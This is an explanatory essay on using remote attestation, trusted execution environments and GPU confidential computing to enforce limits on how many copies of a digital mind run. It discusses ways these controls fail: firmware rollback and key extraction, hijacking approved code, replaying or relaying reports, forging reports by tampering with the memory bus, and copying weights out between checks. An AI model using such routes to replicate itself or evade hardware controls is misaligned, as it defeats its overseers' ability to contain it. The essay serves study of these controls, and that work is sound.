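# Remote attestation and trusted hardware for limiting how many copies of a digital mind run

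## What a limit on running copies would ask of hardware

Remote attestation is a technique for checking from a distance which software a computer has loaded. A chip in the machine signs a short statement about that software with a secret key held inside the chip, and anyone who receives the statement can verify the signature without taking the operator's word for it. The technique grew out of work on security chips for personal computers, and cloud customers now use it to process sensitive data on someone else's servers. Writers on AI policy have proposed using it to control where AI models run and in how many places.

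The same hardware might one day help limit how many copies of a digital mind run at once. A digital mind is a mind that runs as software, whether an AI system or an emulated human brain. If people can store such minds as files, they can also copy them, and a society may want an instance cap, a rule that any one mind may have at most N running copies, or instances, at the same time. To enforce a cap, the enforcer must learn something about computers that it neither owns nor can see into, which is roughly the problem attestation was built to solve.

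### Minds stored as files

Researchers disagree about whether any digital mind exists yet, partly because they define the term differently. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, include any computer system capable of subjective experience, including brain simulations. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin (2024), in *Digital Minds*, use a similar definition and thought it unlikely that the AI systems of the time qualified, but reported the philosopher David Chalmers's 2023 estimate of 5 to 10% for large language models. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, sets consciousness aside and counts systems by observable traits, such as stable goals and a coherent personality, but still finds digital minds "largely hypothetical" for now. The 67 experts whom Caviola and Saad surveyed in early 2025 gave a median probability of 90% that digital minds are possible in principle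 and 20% that someone will have created one by 2030. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who take the prospect seriously.

A mind file is the stored data from which someone can start a digital mind. For an AI system, it holds the weights, which are the numbers fixed by training, plus any saved state such as memories. For an emulated brain, it holds a model of the brain and its current condition. Copying the file is exact and costs almost nothing. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each fills a terabyte, which a network link of ten gigabits per second can transfer in under fifteen minutes. Running each copy costs money because every instance needs processors and electricity. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes fast, exact reproduction as a basic feature of software, provided there is hardware to run it on.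 People who want to limit copies therefore look at chips.

### Why anyone would want a limit

Shulman and Bostrom argue that mass copying would strain ordinary egalitarian norms even if everyone followed them in good faith. Suppose a state pays each of its ten million people a basic income of 1,000 a month, and a company then starts ninety million digital minds with an equal claim. If the budget stays at ten billion, each share falls to 100. They argue that an equal stipend would keep falling, below what a human needs to live and towards what a digital mind needs to keep running. Allocating money by how much it benefits each recipient would treat humans even worse, because the money that sustains a human for one more day might sustain a digital mind for a year. If firms also keep producing minds until a mind's wage only just covers its running cost, wages fall towards that cost and more beings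 need the stipend.

Voting raises a similar problem, because under one person, one vote, a population that can multiply within hours would soon become the majority and control transfers and the system of property rights. Shulman and Bostrom describe two ways to avoid these results, which a society could combine. It could favour humans over digital minds of equal moral status and greater need, or restrict how digital minds reproduce, which would infringe reproductive liberty if applied to humans.

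One defense of restricting copies appeals to what people would accept for themselves. If humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor, societies would surely regulate this. Prospective parents might have to post a bond to cover the child's needs or apply for a permit under a quota. If humans could duplicate themselves, constitutions would change to stop people from winning elections by paying for clones. The original person might have to share a single vote with the duplicates, so that with k copies, the original and each copy would cast 1/(k + 1) of a vote. Any such rule requires counting the copies, just as a cap does.

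In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman present the argument as a list of tentative theses. They write that when someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy must either modify one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds. A safety net would require rules on reproduction in the short run, whereas for humans the question arises only in the very long run. Regulation should also prevent the creation of minds that would not have good enough lives. To remove the incentive for illegal mass replication, the resulting copies might face limits on their political power, even though they have the same moral status as other minds. Because so much of moral importance could happen inside computers, society would need to govern any hardware that could run a digital mind, including privately owned machines. Bostrom and Shulman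 give no number for a cap, and they considered government regulation premature at the time of writing.

Two objections bear on how much a cap could achieve. An online commentary, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, argues that the paper conflates two ways in which digital minds might outweigh humans: a single mind might gain more from resources than any human can, or a great many minds might together gain more. A cap limits only the second. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a digital mind on fast hardware could live thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, and a cap of one instance would not prevent that. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* finds the list of propositions too conservative and too anthropomorphic, an attempt to apply human-rights thinking to beings it may not fit. This criticism also applies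 to a cap, which assumes that minds can be counted. Shiller notes that one model on one cluster of chips might hold conversations as a hundred different virtual friends, and it is hard to say whether that makes one mind or a hundred.

### Fingerprints, keys and protected hardware

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, turns the word "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba, and turns "Hello", with a capital, into 64 characters that begin 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash, so the string works as a fingerprint. Changing one weight in a mind file changes the fingerprint completely, but two copies have the same fingerprint because it depends only on the content.

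Public-key cryptography gives each party a private key, which the owner keeps secret, and a linked public key, which the owner shares freely. The owner makes a digital signature with the private key, and anyone can check it with the public one. In a toy version of RSA, one of the older schemes, the public key might be the numbers 33 and 3, and the private key the number 7. To sign the number 4, the owner raises it to the seventh power, getting 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. To check it, a reader cubes 16, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4. Only someone who knows the 7 can reliably sign any number. A key this small is useless because anyone can factor 33 into 3 and 11 and work out the 7, but real RSA keys use numbers of more than six hundred digits, which nobody can factor with present computers. In practice people sign a file's hash, so one short signature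 can cover a terabyte of data. The keys also provide secrecy, because anyone can encrypt a message with the public key but only the private key can decrypt it. A developer could therefore encrypt a mind file, then encrypt its decryption key with one chip's public key, so that only that chip could recover the key.

A trusted platform module, or TPM, is a small security chip that holds keys of this kind and records which software the machine has started. Arthur and Challener explain in *Platform Configuration Registers* that each new entry passes through a one-way hash, so software cannot remove an entry once the chip has recorded it. Many laptops use this record to protect an encrypted disk. The TPM releases the disk key only if the record of startup software matches the expected one, so a thief who boots a different system cannot get the key. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library*,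 the industry specification for these chips, reached version 185 in March 2026. A TPM does not shield running programs from the person who operates the machine.

That person is the host, a term that also covers the operating software under the host's control. A cloud customer can encrypt data on disk and in transit, but the provider can still read the memory of the virtual machines it runs, as the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI points out. A trusted execution environment, or TEE, prevents this. It is a part of the processor that keeps code and data away from the host's software, typically by encrypting the memory they occupy. A TEE that protects a single program is called an enclave, though ANSSI uses the word for isolated environments in general. Intel's SGX is the best-known example. A bank could put the program that checks passwords in an enclave and leave the rest of its website outside.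 A confidential virtual machine, such as those provided by AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, protects a whole virtual computer, including its operating system. According to the vendor Edgeless Systems, it can run any workload without modification, so a hospital could move its entire patient-record server into one.

Large AI models run mostly on accelerator chips, so protecting only the main processor would mean running them there, much more slowly. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites tests of DeepSeek models in which graphics processors ran on average twelve times as fast as ordinary processors. A large mind would also run on many accelerators at once, so a limit expressed as a number of machines would require a way to attest which chips belong to the same cluster. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists this as an unsolved problem.

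In remote attestation, the hardware hashes the code and data it has loaded, then signs this hash, called a measurement, to produce an attestation report. A verifier compares the measurement with the value it expects. *Who Governs the Machine* (2026) describes the report as binding what is running to where it is running, with no need to trust the software above the hardware. All of these checks depend on the root of trust, the component and secret key that must be sound for the results to be reliable.

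### Engineering borrowed from elsewhere

No published design appears to apply attestation to an instance cap on digital minds, which is unsurprising because the subject barely exists as a field, according to the online post *Digital minds governance*. The nearest design is in *Secure homes for digital people* (Christiano 2021), which aims to stop anyone from duplicating or rewinding a digital person without that person's permission. A trusted device holds a secret key and a counter. It signs each input together with the current count and advances the counter, and the person's encrypted program accepts only inputs with the right number. A second instance started from the same state has no valid inputs of its own to run on. However, Christiano wants the person to decide how many copies run, and the scheme lets them authorise as many as they like. A cap would have to apply even when the person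 wanted more copies.

The rest of the engineering comes from cloud security and from proposals to govern AI chips. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) suggested that attestation could assure customers that a cloud service was not secretly running a weaker model than advertised. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes security mechanisms on AI accelerators so that states can verify agreements with one another, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) outlines hardware-backed certificates for declared training and inference work. None of these discusses digital minds, but their methods carry over to identifying a mind file, because a chip hashes it the same way it hashes any other file. They carry over less well to counting copies. A cloud customer wants to know that the right program is running, and usually wants to start a hundred identical copies when demand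 rises, so the designers of cloud attestation had little reason to make copies distinguishable.

### Three claims a cap could rest on

Let F be a mind file. A cap on F could rest on any of three claims, which differ a great deal in how hard they are to support:

- identity: this machine runs F;
- ceiling: at most N certified machines run F;
- exclusion: nobody runs F anywhere else.

Attestation provides most of what the identity claim requires. *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments* (2022) defines it as one software environment proving that a specific program is running in specific hardware. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the proof depends on the quality of the trusted execution environment, how current the list of approved software is, and the vendor's own attestation service. *Hardware-rooted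 attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) acknowledges that hardware attestation shifts trust to the chip vendor and the verifier but does not remove the need for it.

Enforcing the limit requires a protocol on top of attestation. Suppose N is three, and machines A, B and C have each sent a valid report that they run F. If machine D then loads F, it can send a valid report too, because each report describes only the machine that sent it. All four reports are true, but the limit has been exceeded. To prevent this, someone has to keep F encrypted, release its key only to certified machines, record which of them are running it and refuse the fourth. The idea of hardware-backed limits on use predates AI policy. In *Virtual Monotonic Counters and Count-Limited Objects*, Sarmenta, van Dijk and colleagues built counters on an ordinary TPM for purposes such as offline payment and digital rights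 management. Gomes proposes what he calls single-instance semantics for the most capable AI models, binding them to attested deployments to prevent unauthorised replication. His concern is misuse, and the rule could cover only participating hardware.

No report from compliant hardware can establish exclusion. A computer outside the scheme signs nothing, so the verifier cannot distinguish a hidden instance from no instance. Exclusion would still hold if every readable copy of F had stayed inside certified hardware since F was made, nobody had extracted a key, and nobody could rebuild F from another source. But the developer who trained F, or the clinic that scanned the brain, may have kept a backup from before the scheme began, and attestation cannot reveal whether they did. Christiano's plan also has to deal with unprotected copies. He would distribute the protected version and "hopefully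 destroy any unprotected copies of myself."

Existing AI models show how wide the gap can be. Gomes reports that the repository Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and people run compressed versions on consumer machines with free tools. Chips without attestation will stay in service for years, and American prosecutors have broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia accelerators. Gomes replies that governance can be effective without reaching every chip, as long as it covers new ones. That seems right for policies on large-scale deployment, where the worry is thousands of accelerators working together, but it helps much less with a cap on copies of one mind, which a single extra copy on old hardware would violate.

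How much this matters depends on what the cap is for. A vote or a stipend goes only to a mind that claims it, so an election office could limit claims without knowing about copies that stay silent, as long as it could tell when two claimants came from the same file. Preventing abuse is harder because the hidden copies are the ones at risk. Bostrom and Shulman fear that someone could create, imprison and mistreat minds unseen inside a private computer. They suggest giving a digital inspector full access to the machine, so that it can report whether a crime is taking place and then discard its memories of the visit. A TEE would lock out that inspector along with the host, unless the scheme's designers had given the inspector access.

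## How a chip proves what it has loaded

Existing hardware supports the identity claim, that a given machine runs F, better than the other two. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, defines three roles in its architecture for remote attestation. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about its own software, the verifier checks that evidence against expected values, and the relying party decides what to do with the result. Suppose a clinic rents a server in Oslo to run an emulated brain, and a trust company holds the key that decrypts the mind file. The server is the attester and the trust company is the relying party. The company could check the evidence itself or pay a specialist to act as verifier. Under an instance cap, the company would then decide whether to release the key.

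The verifier's result can be delivered in two ways. The server can collect a signed result from the verifier and present it where needed, like a passport. Alternatively, the trust company can itself forward the evidence to the verifier, like an employer ordering a background check. The second method suits a cap better, because the trust company gets a current answer each time a server asks for the key.

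### Measured boot

A TPM gathers its evidence while the machine starts. Each program hashes the next one, sends the hash to the TPM, and only then starts it. The TPM combines each hash with whatever one of its registers already holds:

new = H(old || m)

Here m is the hash of the next program, || means writing two strings one after the other, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256. Engineers call the procedure measured boot.

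As a toy example, suppose H joins the two numbers, written with two digits each, and takes the remainder after division by 97. The register starts at 00. If the firmware's hash is 12, the boot loader's is 45 and the operating system's is 08, the register goes to 12, then to 81 (the remainder of 1245), then to 57 (the remainder of 8108). If someone replaces the boot loader with one whose hash is 46, the final value is 60. Changing the order also changes the result, so with 08 before 45 the register ends at 80. Anyone can work out which extra entry would bring this toy register back to 57, but nobody knows how to do that with SHA-256, and the TPM has no command for setting the register to a chosen value.

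To attest, the TPM signs the register's value with a key that stays inside the chip, and the machine sends the signature with a log of every program it started. The verifier recomputes the value from the log. If the result equals the signed value, the log matches what the TPM recorded, and the verifier can look up each entry in its list of approved software.

Nothing measures the first program in the sequence, so an attacker could replace it with one that sends the TPM the original's hash, and every later entry would look normal. The root of trust therefore includes that first program as well as the TPM's key. The list of approved software also gets long, because it has to cover everything from the firmware to the operating system, and each update adds new hashes. Even a perfect record would not be enough to enforce a cap, because a TPM does not protect the computer's memory. An administrator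 could start the approved software, wait until F was running and copy it out.

### The launch measurement

A TEE needs a shorter list, because the hardware measures only the protected program or virtual machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes AMD's version. A small separate processor on the same chip, the AMD Secure Processor, builds the virtual machine one page of memory at a time. For each page, it makes a record of the page's address, type and permissions, a SHA-384 hash of its contents, and the current digest. It hashes this record to get the new digest, and the digest after the last page is the measurement. Loading the same pages in a different order changes the measurement, just as starting programs in a different order changes a TPM's register. Loading them at different addresses also changes the measurement, whereas a TPM's register depends only on the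 programs' hashes and their order.

The measurement covers the whole launch image, which typically holds virtual firmware, a Linux kernel, a small starting file system, the kernel's command line and the initial state of the processor. It does not cover anything the virtual machine loads later from a disk or a network, so it would not cover a mind file loaded that way. For one page that holds fresh secret keys, the measurement includes only the page's position, because hashing its contents would give every launch a different value. Launches of the same image in Oslo and Lyon therefore have the same measurement.

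Intel's two designs use the same idea but divide the work differently.

| Hardware | What goes into the measurement | What signs the report | Whose certificate vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPM | Each start-up program, in order | The TPM | The TPM's maker |
| Intel SGX | The enclave's pages, with their positions and permissions | A separate Intel enclave on the same machine | Intel |
| Intel TDX | The virtual machine's initial contents | A separate Intel enclave on the same machine | Intel |
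| AMD SEV-SNP | The virtual machine's initial pages, with positions, types and permissions | The AMD Secure Processor | AMD |

Intel calls its signed report a quote. An SGX program first gets a local report from the processor, which only another enclave on the same chip can check. Intel's quoting enclave checks it and signs a version that outsiders can verify. SGX also reports a hash of the enclave author's public key, so a verifier can choose to accept anything that author has signed. TDX adds four registers, similar to a TPM's, where a virtual machine can record what it loads after launch.

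### From signature to chip maker

A signature is only useful if the verifier knows whose key made it. A certificate is a signed statement in which the owner of one key vouches for another. AMD keeps a root key in secure hardware and uses it only to certify an intermediate key for each family of processors. The intermediate key certifies the signing key of each individual chip, and that key signs the reports. Asad and colleagues set out what the verifier does:

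1. It reads the chip's identifier and firmware version from the report and fetches the matching certificates from AMD.
2. It checks that the root key signed the intermediate certificate and that the intermediate key signed the chip's certificate, and it looks for the chip on AMD's list of revoked certificates.
3. It checks the chip's signature on the report.
4. It compares the contents of the report with what it expects.

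The verifier should store its own copy of AMD's root key. If it downloaded the key each time, someone who controlled the network could send a false key and matching false certificates.

In the last step, the verifier must check more than the measurement. A flag in the report shows whether the launch allowed debugging, which lets the host read the protected memory. With debugging on, a host could launch the right image and copy out the mind file, and the measurement would still be correct. The verifier also has to know which measurement to expect. Someone must build the approved image independently and get the same bytes, which is difficult because even a timestamp that the build process writes into a single file changes the result.

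SEV-SNP lets the owner of an image sign the expected measurement in advance, in what AMD calls an identity block. The secure processor compares the block with the image at launch and stops the launch if they differ. A host can leave the block out, but then the report lacks the hash of the owner's key, and the trust company can refuse to release anything. The company also would not need to track every approved version, since it could accept any image signed by a particular licensing authority.

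Enforcing a cap on copies also depends on which key signed the report. Some cloud companies do not want customers to learn which physical chip they are using, so AMD offers them an alternative signing key whose certificate omits the chip's identifier. A registry trying to count machines would have to refuse reports signed this way, because it could not tell whether two reports came from the same machine. Reports signed with the chip's own key still would not show how many instances were running, because one processor can typically hold the memory keys of a few hundred confidential virtual machines at once, all with the same chip identifier.

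### AMD's versioned key

Verifiers care about the firmware version because old firmware may have flaws that let a host forge reports. In AMD's earlier SEV design, each chip had one fixed signing key, and the report only stated which version was running. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes how an attacker could install old, flawed firmware, extract the key and then sign reports claiming any version.

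SEV-SNP ties the key itself to the version. The factory burns a secret, the root seed, into each chip. Version numbers run from 0 to 255, and each number has its own secret value s:

s(255) = root seed

s(v − 1) = H(s(v))

The value for version 254 is the root seed hashed once, and the value for version 20 is the root seed hashed 235 times. Firmware at version 20 can therefore get the key for version 19 by hashing its own value once more. To get the key for version 21, it would have to reverse the hash, which nobody knows how to do.

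Code in the chip's permanent memory does this calculation at start-up, before any replaceable firmware runs. It locks the root seed and erases the values for every version above the current one. If the current version is 20, it passes on s(19), from which the firmware can derive older keys. It also puts a string of zeros in front of s(20), hashes the combination once, and passes on the result. The zeros ensure that this result is not a link in the chain.

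Shen and Qin describe three such chains, for the boot loader, the SEV firmware and the processor's microcode in this order, on Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. The output of each chain is the starting value of the next. With the boot loader at version 4, the SEV firmware at 20 and the microcode at 200, the chains take 251, 235 and 55 hashes from the root seed, plus one hash with zeros at the end of each, for a total of 544. Changing any of the three versions changes the final key. Asad and colleagues write that someone who knows the signing key for one version cannot compute the key for any other. This is consistent with Shen and Qin's account, because someone who stole only the finished key would not have s(19), which the firmware has.

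AMD lets new firmware use older keys because certificates take time to issue. After an update, a server can keep signing with the previous version's key until AMD certifies the new key. The attestation report includes both the running version and the version whose key signed it. The verifier checks the second against its minimum, because that is the version the signature supports.

The scheme is meant to guarantee that a flaw in old firmware doesn't compromise newer versions. Suppose researchers find a flaw in version 19, AMD releases version 20, and the trust company stops accepting anything lower. A host who reinstalls version 19 and breaks into it can obtain the keys for version 19 and below but cannot sign as version 20, so the trust company doesn't have to rely on the host's claim that it has updated. This protection depends on the root seed staying secret, but Shen and Qin extracted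 it from a Milan chip using only software.

### Why the verifier sends a random number

A signed report remains valid after the software it describes has stopped. A host could run the approved software on Monday, save the report, start a modified version on Tuesday and send Monday's report. To prevent this, the verifier sends a new, long random number, called a nonce, and accepts only a report that contains it. Monday's report cannot contain a nonce generated on Tuesday. In SEV-SNP, the virtual machine can put the nonce in a 64-byte field whose contents it chooses, and the secure processor signs that field with the rest of the report.

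The nonce shows that the report is recent, but not that it came from the machine the verifier is communicating with. A host could run the approved software on one server and a modified version on another, and have the second forward the verifier's requests to the first. The approved software can defeat this by creating a new key pair in protected memory and putting a hash of the public key into the report beside the nonce. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so it and a 32-byte nonce exactly fill the 64-byte space. The trust company then encrypts the key for the mind file with that public key, so only the attested software can decrypt it, even if the message passes through the modified server.

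### How a mind file enters the measurement

No chip maker's document describes this procedure for digital minds, but the two methods used for any large file would apply. The simpler one is to make F part of the launch image. The measurement then depends on every byte of F, so the verifier can tell from a single number that this exact file was in memory when the machine started, without trusting any program to have checked it.

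This method has two serious drawbacks. The secure processor, a small microcontroller that AMD intended for occasional security tasks, would have to process a one-terabyte mind file as about 244 million separate four-kilobyte pages. The worse drawback is that the host supplies the launch image in readable form, and the secure processor encrypts the pages only as it loads them. A host that received F this way could keep a copy and run it on an ordinary computer, which a cap is supposed to prevent.

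The other method is to launch a small program, a loader, and let it fetch F. Suppose the loader's code contains the hash of the encrypted version of F. The steps would be:

1. The host starts the loader, and the hardware measures it, including the hash it contains.
2. The loader creates a key pair and requests a report with the nonce and the hash of its public key.
3. The trust company checks the report and sends the key for F, encrypted so that only this loader can open it.
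4. The loader copies the encrypted file from the host's disk, hashes it and stops if the hash is wrong.
5. If the hash is right, the loader decrypts F in protected memory and starts the mind.

The host handles only encrypted data. AI companies can already buy something close to this. NVIDIA offers a reference architecture for protecting commercial models, in which the model stays encrypted until the hardware passes attestation. A key broker service then releases the decryption key into protected memory.

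Here the evidence that F is running is less direct. The measurement identifies only the loader, so someone has to read the loader's code and confirm that it stops when the hash is wrong. The verifier can make the code easier to check by insisting on a loader that does little else. If the loader instead takes the expected hash from a settings file, one measurement covers every mind the loader might run, and the report has to state the hash separately. In a general method that Asad and colleagues describe, the software writes a list of claims and puts the hash of the list into the report's 64 free bytes. A loader could list the nonce, its public key and the fingerprint of F. The verifier would then rely on the loader to write the right fingerprint.

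The loader can check the file in pieces instead of hashing the whole terabyte before starting, which would take a while. A hash tree, which Linux already uses to protect disks, hashes each four-kilobyte block, groups the hashes into further blocks, hashes those, and repeats until one hash remains. The loader needs to contain only that last hash. With 128 hashes to a block, checking any data block in a one-terabyte file takes five hash calculations.

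If two companies encrypt the same brain model with different keys, the encrypted files have different hashes, and a registry that listed minds by those hashes would count one mind as two. The loader would need to hash the decrypted file as well and report that hash. Saved state is harder to verify because it changes as the mind forms memories. A loader that checked the entire mind file against a fixed hash would reject the mind's own updated state the next day. It could instead check only the weights against a fixed hash, and accept saved state only if an earlier, properly attested session had signed it. The measurement would then show which weights the mind was running on, and a chain of signatures going back to the first session would verify its memories.

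### Adding the GPU

A large mind would run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the verifier also needs evidence about them. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the process for two recent generations of NVIDIA chips. The GPU starts only with firmware signed by NVIDIA. This firmware and the GPU's driver, which runs inside a confidential virtual machine on the main processor, agree on a shared secret key and encrypt what they send each other. The GPU then supplies its own attestation report, and the virtual machine runs programs on the GPU only after the attestation succeeds. The GPU's signing key works much like AMD's. NVIDIA burns it into the chip at the factory and never exposes it to software.

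The GPU's report covers its firmware and settings, but not which virtual machine is sending it work or which weights it holds. A host could connect a genuine GPU to an unprotected computer, send it F, and obtain a valid GPU report. The evidence therefore has to begin with the main processor, whose report identifies the software in the virtual machine, including the code that checks the GPU and the loader that checks F. If the verifier trusts that code, it can rely on the code's finding that the GPU is genuine and in protected mode. The measured software also has to establish that the two chips are connected, because sending both the same nonce would show only that both reports are recent.

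How large a mind this could protect depends on how many GPUs a single attested machine can combine. NVIDIA's documentation shows that GPU confidential computing already supported work spread over several GPUs by April 2026, when *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) stated that it did not and concluded that it suits limited checks on single chips. Ansari took the claim from an earlier report by Petrie and colleagues.

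The August 2025 white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur describes a mode in which one confidential virtual machine uses eight Hopper GPUs. The links between those GPUs are not encrypted, so parts of the mind would travel between chips in readable form. For this mode, NVIDIA attests both the GPUs and the four switches that connect them. On the newer Blackwell generation, a virtual machine can also use up to eight GPUs, with encrypted links. Software support for this came later than the white paper suggests. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user started a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs and found that the links did not appear. Someone replied that support would come in the next release, and a user later confirmed that eight-GPU systems with the B200, a Blackwell chip, were working. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*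 now lists the B200 for multi-GPU use, and NVIDIA's *Release Notes* add its successor, the B300.

Eight Hopper H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory between them, too little for a one-terabyte mind file, but eight B200s have about 1.4 terabytes. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* now describes a larger protected area that covers a whole rack, with 72 GPUs of the new Rubin generation and 36 main processors, though this is the company's account of its own product. NVIDIA announced rack-scale protection at the CES trade show in January 2026, three months before Ansari's paper, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. Ansari's wider point still applies to training runs that use thousands of GPUs. Running a single mind may need far fewer, although one that spanned several racks would raise the unsolved problem of attesting which chips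 form one cluster.

Some products with this label would not support a cap. NVIDIA offers one called Confidential Bare Metal for racks of 72 Blackwell GPUs. According to the vendor Super Protocol (2026), NVIDIA announced it for existing systems on 21 October 2026. The customer rents or owns the entire machine and has to build and secure its operating system. This keeps the data centre's owner out, but NVIDIA says the customer's host software and administrators "remain trusted". That suits an AI laboratory worried that the owner will steal its model. Under a cap, though, the laboratory may be the party that wants an extra copy, and its administrators would be trusted. The trust company would do better to insist on confidential virtual machines or containers, which isolate the mind from the host's software no matter who controls that software.

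## Proving what code does after it has loaded

A launch measurement describes a machine at the moment it starts. Suppose the trust company checks the Oslo server's report at 9 a.m. and releases the key for F. By noon the server could be doing something different, and its measurement would still be the same. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust relationships in confidential virtual machines, describes remote attestation as a way to verify a workload's initial state.

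### Hijacking an approved program

A TEE keeps the host out of protected memory, but the program inside still has to accept messages from outside. Suppose the software that runs an emulated brain sets aside 256 bytes for each message and fails to check the length. A 300-byte message spills into the neighbouring memory, which may hold the address of the next instruction to run. Whoever wrote the message can then choose that address. Modern processors can refuse to execute data as code, so the attacker instead uses return-oriented programming, which strings together fragments of the program's own code to do something new, such as sending out the key for F. The approved code is unchanged, so hashing it again would still give the approved value.

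An attacker can also change the code's data instead of its route, for example by overwriting the variable that records whether a visitor has logged in. An attacker with physical access may not need a software bug to do this. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used a small device on the memory bus to discard writes, so that a protected virtual machine kept reading old data as if it were current.

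### Recording what loads later

TDX's four runtime registers, which work like a TPM's, address part of this problem. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture produces suitable entries. It hashes each file covered by its policy before the system runs or opens it, logs the hash and adds it to a TPM register. SEV-SNP has no runtime registers, so a virtual machine on AMD hardware would need something like a software TPM inside its protected memory.

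These records expose an attacker who hijacks the mind's software and then downloads a copying tool, because the tool's hash enters the register before the tool runs. They don't reveal an attacker who uses only code already in memory. The operating system makes the entries, so an attacker who takes over its kernel can stop further recording, although the earlier entries remain.

Hashing a file as it loads adds little overhead, but the verifier's list of approved software now has to cover every file the system opens, and an ordinary Linux server opens thousands. The list could be much shorter for a server that runs only a single mind.

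### Asking again

The trust company could also request a new report every hour, with a new nonce each time. The launch measurement would stay the same, because the hardware computes it only once, so each new report would show little except that the virtual machine was still running on genuine hardware. If the virtual machine kept runtime registers, the report would also reveal anything it had loaded in the past hour.

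An attacker can still act between two checks. Each one-terabyte copy takes under fifteen minutes, so an hourly check leaves time for four. No practical interval, even five minutes, is short enough to prevent copying, because the host already has the encrypted file on its own disk and needs only the 32-byte key, which fits in a single network packet. Re-attestation is more useful for confirming that a registered instance is still running approved software, and even then it relies on hardware that has not been compromised. On Intel TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues used their device to forge attestation reports.

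### Reporting the path a program took

Control-flow attestation tries to detect the hijacking itself. Its first full statement was Abera, Asokan and colleagues (2016), in *C-FLAT*, a design for small embedded devices. The verifier analyses the program in advance, divides it into blocks of instructions that end in a jump, and works out which sequences of blocks are legitimate. While the program runs, an isolated measurement engine updates a hash at every jump:

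H(new) = H(H(previous), block)

Suppose H is the toy function from the measured-boot example. The program runs block 11, then block 22 if the visitor has logged in or block 33 otherwise, and finally block 44. Starting from 00, the logged-in path ends at 15 and the other path at 48. If an attacker breaks in during block 33 and jumps to block 22 before block 44 runs, the result is 25, which is not on the verifier's list. If the attacker changes the login variable instead, the result is 15, which is a legitimate value, but a verifier who knows that nobody logged in will still notice the attack.

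Loops complicate this, because each number of repetitions would give a different hash. C-FLAT treats each loop as a separate small program and reports how many times each path through it ran. Abera and colleagues tested the design on a Raspberry Pi running the 13,000-instruction controller of an open-source syringe pump. They built one attack that started the pump without a request, a second that changed the dose, and a third that altered the table the program uses to identify which key a user has pressed. C-FLAT detected all three, because the first produced an unknown hash and the other two produced wrong loop counts.

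Attestation added 1.2 seconds when the pump dispensed half a millilitre, which takes an hour at a typical medical rate, and 4.8 seconds when it dispensed two millilitres. This delay is negligible for a syringe pump, which spends most of its time waiting, but a mind would compute continuously. Abera and colleagues cite a figure of about 3,700 processor cycles for each switch into the secure part of one ARM chip. A million switches a second would take 3.7 billion cycles, more than many processor cores can supply in that time, and ordinary programs often jump hundreds of millions of times a second.

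More recent designs reduce the overhead of recording each jump. *RunPBA* (2025) uses existing security features in commercial microcontrollers instead of custom hardware. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) moves the technique to ordinary applications and keeps the log in a protected area within the same process, so making an entry adds about as much overhead as an ordinary function call. The total overhead still depends on how many jumps the system logs. In that paper's benchmarks, the Python interpreter and the chess engine Stockfish constantly make jumps that the system has to log, while numerical programs rarely do.

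The verifier also has to interpret the result. A program with 30 independent yes-or-no branches has about a billion possible paths, and complex programs have too many to list. According to *Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* (2026), most recent systems therefore send the whole log instead of one hash. At eight bytes per jump, logging 100 million jumps a second would produce 800 megabytes of evidence every second. A hijacked program might also not send its log, so some designs interrupt the program and send the log anyway when the log is full, a timer runs out or the program finishes.

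For a digital mind built on a neural network, the overhead of attesting the execution path might be manageable, because the network's arithmetic contains few jumps. But the path would reveal little. A neural network goes through nearly the same instructions whatever numbers it multiplies, so software running another mind of the same size would produce almost the same path. Most of the arithmetic would also happen on GPUs, and work on attesting paths that span CPUs and GPUs has only begun, with projects such as *WarpGuard* (2026). It would make more sense to attest the paths of the small programs around the network, which handle keys and incoming messages.

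Even there, C-FLAT misses attacks that change a program's data without changing the path it follows, which matters a great deal for a cap. Suppose a program looks up a reply's address in memory and sends whatever is stored there. An attacker who changes that address to the location of the key for F makes the program send out the key while still following the correct path. Abera and colleagues exclude these attacks from their design and leave them for later work.

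Detection also comes too late if the key has already left the machine. *HPCCFA* (2026) distinguishes control-flow attestation, which lets someone verify afterwards the path a program took, from control-flow integrity, which blocks certain illegitimate jumps as they happen. Intel's processors have offered control-flow integrity for some years. Prevention is more useful for enforcing a cap than a later report. The trust company would probably gain most by insisting on a small message-handling program, written in a language that checks memory bounds, with control-flow integrity switched on.

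### Minds that change their own files

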